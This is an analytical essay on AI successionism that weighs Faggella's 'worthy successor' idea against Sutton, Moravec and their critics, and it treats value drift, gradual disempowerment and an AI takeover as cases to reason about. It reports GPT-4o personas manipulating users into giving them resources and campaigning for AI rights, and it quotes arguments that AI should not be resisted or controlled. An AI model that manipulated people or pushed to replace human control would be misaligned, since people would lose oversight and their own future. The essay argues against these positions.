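Erler's argument isn't aimed at Faggella, who has said that he wants minds with richer experience than ours. Faggella told the audience at his New York symposium that the flame of consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. The argument applies more to a researcher from a major AI company whom Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, describes meeting over drinks afterwards. He didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on. But human text alone doesn't seem to be enough for that, since a library contains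 it too.

### A mistake nobody could correct

At a probability of 36%, a company might reasonably let a system end conversations that seem to distress it. If the system turns out to feel nothing, the company has lost very little and can change the policy. But if a handover ended in human extinction, on the invented figures there would be a 64% chance that nobody was left to have any experiences or to discover the mistake. Kulveit similarly argues that because we understand consciousness and value so poorly, replacing humanity might permanently sacrifice all value.

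One could multiply probability by value and argue that a 36% chance of trillions of blissful minds outweighs the certain existence of eight billion ordinary ones. Such reasoning can lead to extreme conclusions. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel reviews three recent books on the moral claims of animals and machines and finds principles that, taken at face value, could give humans very low moral priority. He notes that all three books still make fairly conservative recommendations for the near term.

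The multiplication leaves out the option of waiting. If people wait until they know whether the system is conscious, and hand over only if it is, they keep the same 36% chance of the great future and also keep the human future in the other 64% of cases. Waiting has risks. Some other disaster might strike first, and conscious AIs might suffer unrecognised in the meantime. We could stop mistreating them once we found out, but that wouldn't help those who had already suffered. These risks are good reasons to study AI consciousness urgently and to treat doubtful cases with care, but they don't justify risking the whole human future on a doubtful test.

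### More of what?

Even if we were certain that a successor was conscious, we would have to choose a standard before we could say that its existence was better than ours. Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes several by which a machine could outrank a human. If the standard is pleasure, a machine capable of vastly more happiness might deserve greater moral weight. On a Kantian view, it would need superior rational capacities. On another view, it would need to flourish more richly in activities such as friendship and creative play. These standards can conflict, since an ecstatic machine with no friends and little ability to reason would rank above us only on the first.

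Faggella's standard is potentia, a word that the LessWrong critic thinks he invented to escape the test of maximisation. Complexity fails that test. One precise version of it, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A million repetitions of "ab" need only a very short program. The works of Shakespeare need a much longer one, and a random string of the same length needs an even longer one because it has no patterns to exploit. Maximising complexity in this sense would therefore fill the universe with noise. Maximising negentropy, the opposite of entropy, would leave the universe motionless at absolute zero.

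Intelligence seems to avoid this problem, but the critic thinks that is only because nobody can define it mathematically. If it were defined, the critic expects that somebody would soon find an equally silly way to maximize it, and perhaps a silly way to maximize potentia too.

The complaint that potentia is vague is fair, and the vagueness matters because Faggella wants to use the word for a ranking, which needs a measure. Many good things are hard to define, including the forests and the love that the critic defends, but someone who can't say exactly what makes a forest good has a reason to be careful with it.

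Readers were divided over the forest. One thought the "forest successionist" was clearly right and couldn't see what the opposing view was. The reader who described a better forest pointed out that many "real" forests are already the result of human choices. Loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, and an invasive fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut in the East. Five hundred years ago the trees were bigger and the wildlife more varied. On this view, there is nothing sacred about the forest that happens to exist now, or about humanity as it happens to exist now.

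But that reader wouldn't replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. The new forest would stand beside old ones, and visitors could compare them. This is a good argument for trying new kinds of mind, perhaps including much better ones, but it gives little support to replacing the existing kinds, after which no comparison would be possible.

Faggella's defender on LessWrong thinks that growth in potentia has to respect individuals, and connects potentia with research on open-endedness, which studies systems that keep producing novelty without a fixed target. Respect for individuals largely answers the objection about maximising, because it limits what anyone may do in pursuit of growth. Producing noise would not meet this requirement. But a successor that switched off its uploaded humans when it found a better use for their hardware would be growing at the expense of individuals,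 so if the defender is right about potentia, Faggella's "delightful bowing out" violates it.

The critic also applies potentia to romantic relationships. In an essay on AI romantic partners, Faggella recommends the kind that would spur men to focus and work harder. The critic objects that this leaves out love for another person. One essay can't settle what potentia includes, but it suggests checking what a standard implies about a marriage before using it to rank humanity against its replacement.

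### Horseshoe crabs

Faggella compares humans with horseshoe crabs. A crab has no concept of music or mathematics, and few of us think life should have stopped with crabs for their sake. We may be just as unaware of goods beyond our own. At the New York symposium, he contrasted such "cosmic questions" with tying our moral hopes forever to 23 chromosomes.

Samuel denies that there is a cosmic vantage point from which to answer these questions. Value, she writes, is "always value to someone", and we are valuable to ourselves. When we say that a world with Mozart is better than a world of crabs, we are judging by human standards. The philosopher Shannon Vallor challenges the ranking for a different reason, arguing in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. To call a machine superhuman, we must first decide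 which human abilities count, and the ones we leave out may be those that matter most to us.

Neither Samuel nor Vallor argues that humanity should stay as it is. Samuel accepts that people won't look the same in a million years, and Vallor calls humanism "naive" when it locates value only in fixed human traits.

Despite these objections, the crab comparison gives us some reason to think that there are goods we can't imagine. Samuel's principle allows for such goods, since a conscious successor would be someone, and its life could be valuable to it. But our lives are valuable to us too, so it no longer follows that either of us should give way to the other. The crabs didn't have to give way to us. They were here hundreds of millions of years before us and still exist, although we now bleed them to test medicines, which is a discouraging precedent for humans living under a superior species.

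In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) offers something closer to the vantage point that Samuel rejects. He suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", and that insisting on our own norms at all costs could be arrogant. Even if he is right, these norms would come from what other minds want, so they would still reflect what is valuable to someone. They might give us reason to get along with other minds without showing that we ought to give way to a better successor.

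### Would our preference settle it?

If there is no agreed scale of value, the preference in Faggella's definition of a worthy successor might serve as the test instead. Perhaps nobody needs to measure anything if people meet the machine, get to know it and gladly choose it.

Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some personas of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o have persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. Hardly anyone would want GPT-4o to run the future. To anyone who thinks those users foolish, Kulveit replies that AI will only get better at manipulation.

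The LessWrong critic uses a harsher comparison to dispute the claim that we must really prefer whatever we keep choosing. Someone force-fed enough fentanyl would keep choosing it, but that wouldn't make it good for them.

The opposite worry is that we would dismiss a machine that really was wiser. The Forethought essay in favour of handover considers the possibility that reflective AIs will discover moral truths that seem alien to us. David Dalrymple, who until recently led a British government research programme on mathematically verifiable AI, told Faggella in August 2026 that a worthy successor needs wisdom above all, by which he means a grasp of moral facts. But if many people sincerely changed their minds after hearing a machine's surprising conclusion, that would not show the machine was wise, because a manipulative machine could also persuade people of a false conclusion.

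A simple experiment would expose some manipulative systems. Developers could have the same system argue to one group that it deserves to take over and to another that humans should stay in charge. If it persuaded equal numbers in both groups, their agreement would be evidence of its skill at arguing, not of its worthiness.

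## Would a successor's values stay good? The comparison with Sutton and Moravec

Even if everyone agreed that a machine was conscious, wise and kind, Faggella would be asking us to trust it for as long as it held power, which could be billions of years. He also wants it to keep extending itself, so the machine in charge would soon no longer be the one people approved.

### How good values could disappear

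A successor that learns will develop new goals, and one that can rewrite its own code may change much faster. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), a critique that names Faggella, borrows a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark in which trees and insects behave more or less as their genes determine, humans can learn, and machines could change themselves at every level. That flexibility is much of what attracts Faggella, but it would mean that any part of the machine, including its kindness, could change.

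The successor would also build other systems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by reward) and an advocate of succession, described one danger of this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. An AI might send out copies of itself to learn a new game or study Indonesia, then absorb what they found. That information could carry viruses or hidden goals, and Sutton warned that "it could take over you". He expects protecting against such corruption to become a major concern.

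Competition could change the values of a whole population even if no individual AI changed its values. In an invented example, two groups of AIs start with equal resources. The first group uses some of its resources for music, friendship and looking after humans, so the second outgrows it by 1% per generation. The first group's share of all resources falls to 27% after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500.

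Jan Kulveit and colleagues examined a similar process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about human institutions that isn't aimed at Faggella. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill those roles, an organisation that keeps spending money on humans is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. People can object, but their influence shrinks along with their usefulness, even if no AI plots against them.

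A worthy successor with rivals would be in the position of those organisations, because its generosity to humans would use up resources and bring it nothing in return. A successor without rivals would escape this pressure, but only as long as none emerged, even among its own copies around distant stars. If it went wrong for some other reason, nobody would be strong enough to correct it.

### A worked example

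Small risks add up over many generations. In another invented example, each generation of AI designs the next and has a 99% chance of passing on the traits that made the first one worthy. If the chances are independent and a lost trait never comes back, the probability that the traits survive *n* generations is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.99ⁿ. For 100 generations that is about 37%. The result is very sensitive to the starting figure:

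| Chance of keeping the traits in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Teslo found that people in San Francisco talk of self-improving AI systems, with each generation building the next, as perhaps only a few months away. If each generation took a month, 100 generations would take a little over eight years.

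An obvious reply is that competent designers would correct errors, whereas the 37% figure assumes that losses are permanent. If each generation that lacks the traits instead has a 50% chance of being followed by one that has them, the hundredth generation has about a 98% chance of having them, even though the chance of losing them at each step is unchanged.

The reply is right about the arithmetic, so nobody should quote the 37% as a forecast. But the repairs would be hard to make. A computer can check a copied file against the original bit by bit, but a smarter successor is supposed to differ from its parent, and no such check can show whether a different mind still cares about the same things. A generation that had stopped valuing honesty also wouldn't see its dishonesty as a fault. Somebody else would have to remember the old standard and have the power to enforce it. Humans could do this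 at first, but they would lose that power in a handover.

Independence can also fail in the other direction. If competition pushes every generation towards the same loss, the generation that should repair it is under the same pressure that caused it.

Perfect error correction would preserve mistaken values along with good ones. If an eighteenth-century slave-owning society had copied its values without error, its descendants would still own slaves.

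### Human values drift too

Keeping humans in charge wouldn't keep values fixed. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson answers that human values have changed greatly over the history of civilisation, and that we should expect them to keep changing.

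Hanson's point defeats any argument that assumes human values stay steady while machine values drift. The fair comparison is between two kinds of drift, and some constraints have slowed the human kind. People two thousand years apart have had much the same bodies, hunger and fear of death, and nearly all of them began life dependent on an adult who looked after them. Each generation has also overlapped with the last for decades. Machines need not share any of this with us or with each other. These constraints are partly biological, so humans who rewrote their genes or uploaded their minds would lose some of them too.

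Some change in a successor's values would be welcome. Bentham's Bulldog, in the Forethought essay in favour of handover, wants AIs whose values shift as they consider moral arguments, and thinks this much better than locking in the values we have now. On that view, the cause of a change matters more than its size. An AI improves if it gives up a prejudice after hearing a good argument, but not if it gives up kindness because kind AIs were outcompeted, even though it may well be able to argue convincingly for the change afterwards.

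Faggella could accept this distinction. Potentia includes finding new value, so a successor whose values never changed would disappoint him. But he needs a reason to expect that the successor will keep finding new value and not just get better at spreading. Consciousness and autopoiesis don't provide one, because a mind could feel a great deal, spread across the galaxy and grow steadily crueller.

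### Moravec's children and Sutton's

Drift is less of a problem for two older advocates of succession, because they require less of a successor. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's artificial offspring and would eventually take over from us. He expected us to benefit from their work for a while and then fade away like ageing parents. He also described how a person might join them by moving their mind into a machine. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him calling such machines "ourselves in more potent form". Parents expect their children to develop ideas of their own, so some drift is normal on Moravec's picture.

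Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, says much the same. In a July 2023 talk on AI succession, he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). In a 2015 talk, he had imagined everything failing and AI killing us all, and asked whether it was so bad that humans aren't the final form of intelligent life. He later told Jacobin that biological extinction was "not the point", because our understanding and consciousness could go on without "meat humans".

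He gave Patel four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no single point of view, and no government or organisation that could impose one.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The lack of coordination matters most here, because people who could coordinate could decide to stop at the second or third step. Coordination is sometimes possible. Governments that agreed on very little else have cut the number of nuclear warheads far below its Cold War peak, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. AI is a harder case because it promises much more money than nuclear weapons or cloning. Still, the four steps could at most show who will end up with power, not that they will deserve it or use it well. Sutton grants this, and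 told Patel that succession could have good, less good or bad outcomes. His conclusion also covers humans who augment themselves with AI, not only machines that replace humanity.

Sutton nonetheless encourages people to feel positive about it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, planets that give rise to life, and now designed beings. He argues that people can have children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it deliberately. That would be a fairly good answer to the problem of drift if it were true of AI, but engineers train today's systems more than they design them, and often can't explain what the systems do. In *The future of AI*, Sutton also predicts that future systems will keep learning from their own experience. The builders of such a system could not settle in advance what values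 it would have ten years later.

### Would you want a button?

Sutton's favourite comparison is with raising children. The journalist David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay on technologists whom Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* recounts the interview, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces part of the essay. Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked if he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

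No decent parent would want the button, but the reasons parents can do without one don't apply to AI. A child inherits human nature without anyone engineering it, and a child who turns out badly will face neighbours, courts and police of roughly equal strength. Sutton's reply about DNA also doesn't address the worry, because people who object to the killing of everyone they know usually aren't concerned about DNA.

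Patel made better use of the comparison. He pointed out that Nazis were human, yet we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He said good parents don't plan a child's career but do try to raise someone honest who will refuse to do harm, and he suggested the same aim for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

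Sutton then suggested that we might also want change to be voluntary, and called this very important. This brings him closer to Faggella than the 2023 talk suggests. It is also hard to reconcile with telling people not to resist, since a change is voluntary only if they can refuse it.

Price also reports Sutton's view that if AI becomes smarter than people and can therefore become more powerful, there is no obvious reason why it shouldn't. When Patel raised the danger of giving so much power so quickly to beings we don't fully understand, Sutton said most people have never had much influence over atom bombs or nation states anyway. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel answered that Russians under the tsar also had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind before joining the Bolshevik Revolution.

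Patel makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Someone with little power can still lose what they have, and greater intelligence doesn't entitle anyone to take it, just as greater enjoyment wouldn't.

### Why critics group the three, and where the grouping fails

| | Moravec | Sutton | Faggella |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is succession inevitable?** | Yes | Yes, whether to AI or to augmented humans | He suspects that human rule must end |
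| **What standard must a successor meet?** | It carries on from us as our offspring | Greater intelligence brings it to power, and he sets no separate test of worth | It must be conscious, able to extend itself, and more valuable than we are |
| **What happens to humans?** | They enjoy the machines' help for a time, then fade away, unless they upload | AI may displace them, though he would like change to be voluntary | At best, a comfortable bowing out |
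| **What should we do now?** | Welcome the machines as our children | Embrace AI and avoid centralised control | Seek international agreement and hold back for a while |

Faggella, Sutton and Moravec all expect humans to lose their dominant position, and none of them thinks that being human entitles us to keep it. Sigal Samuel's article in Vox defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as our rightful heir and think it wrong to keep the machines down, or even to align them with human values. That objection to control fits Sutton better than Faggella, who is willing to keep AI as a tool for now. At an event reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

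Kulveit's essay quotes Moravec and Sutton as examples of the idea that AIs are our children. It quotes Faggella under other headings, to illustrate contempt for humanity as it is and the belief that AIs could have higher moral standing than humans. Faggella sounds more like someone appointing a ruler, who may reject every candidate, than like a parent, who doesn't have a child only on condition that it turns out better.

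The largest difference is that Faggella thinks some successors would be unworthy. He interviewed Sutton in The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024), an early episode of a series meant to distinguish preferable futures from non-preferable ones. But because he has a standard for successors, he faces an objection that hardly applies to Moravec. If the successor's distant descendants turned out to be unfeeling or cruel, Faggella would have failed by that standard.

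### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit is more interested in why successionism appeals to people at all than in these differences. He treats ideas as competing for adoption, so a false idea can spread because it relieves an inner conflict. Besides the strain on AI builders who know the risks, he lists grief at becoming obsolete, fear of ending up on the wrong side of history, and a long habit of equating technology with progress. Seeing AI as humanity's glorious heir eases all of these at once. He notes that people more commonly find relief in other ways, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

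Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was the commenter who objected that this was bad form. Faggella interviewed him for the Worthy Successor series in *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*. Ngo agreed that such forces are powerful and that people underrate them, but he wanted three separate essays: a neutral one on how clusters of ideas spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and then an account of why successionism spreads. He argued that Kulveit, by combining them, had given the AI safety side a new weapon, a more sophisticated version of calling people who worry about AI neurotic. Ngo admitted making a similar mistake in his own essay about "wokeness".

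Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who expect AI to bring doom, and had some notes towards an essay on them, but that others had already covered the subject well. He doubted that a purely abstract account would work because, in his experience, readers can't see its point without a case study. But he accepted that he should have used several examples.

Ngo is right about the order, but Kulveit's account can be tested. He says the strain grows as strong AI gets nearer and is worst among people close to those building it. If he is right, successionism should be more common inside AI companies than among equally well-informed researchers elsewhere. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. Moravec published *Mind Children* when strong AI looked decades away, so the idea can arise without the strain, though the strain may be necessary for it to spread.

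The resigned laboratory employee whom Teslo met fits the theory only in part. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was still much better than what he feared most, "that we might all die". Kulveit could read this as a frightened man adopting a belief that makes his fear easier to bear. But most people would also choose benevolent AI rule if those were the only two outcomes, and deciding whether they are requires answering the argument for inevitability.
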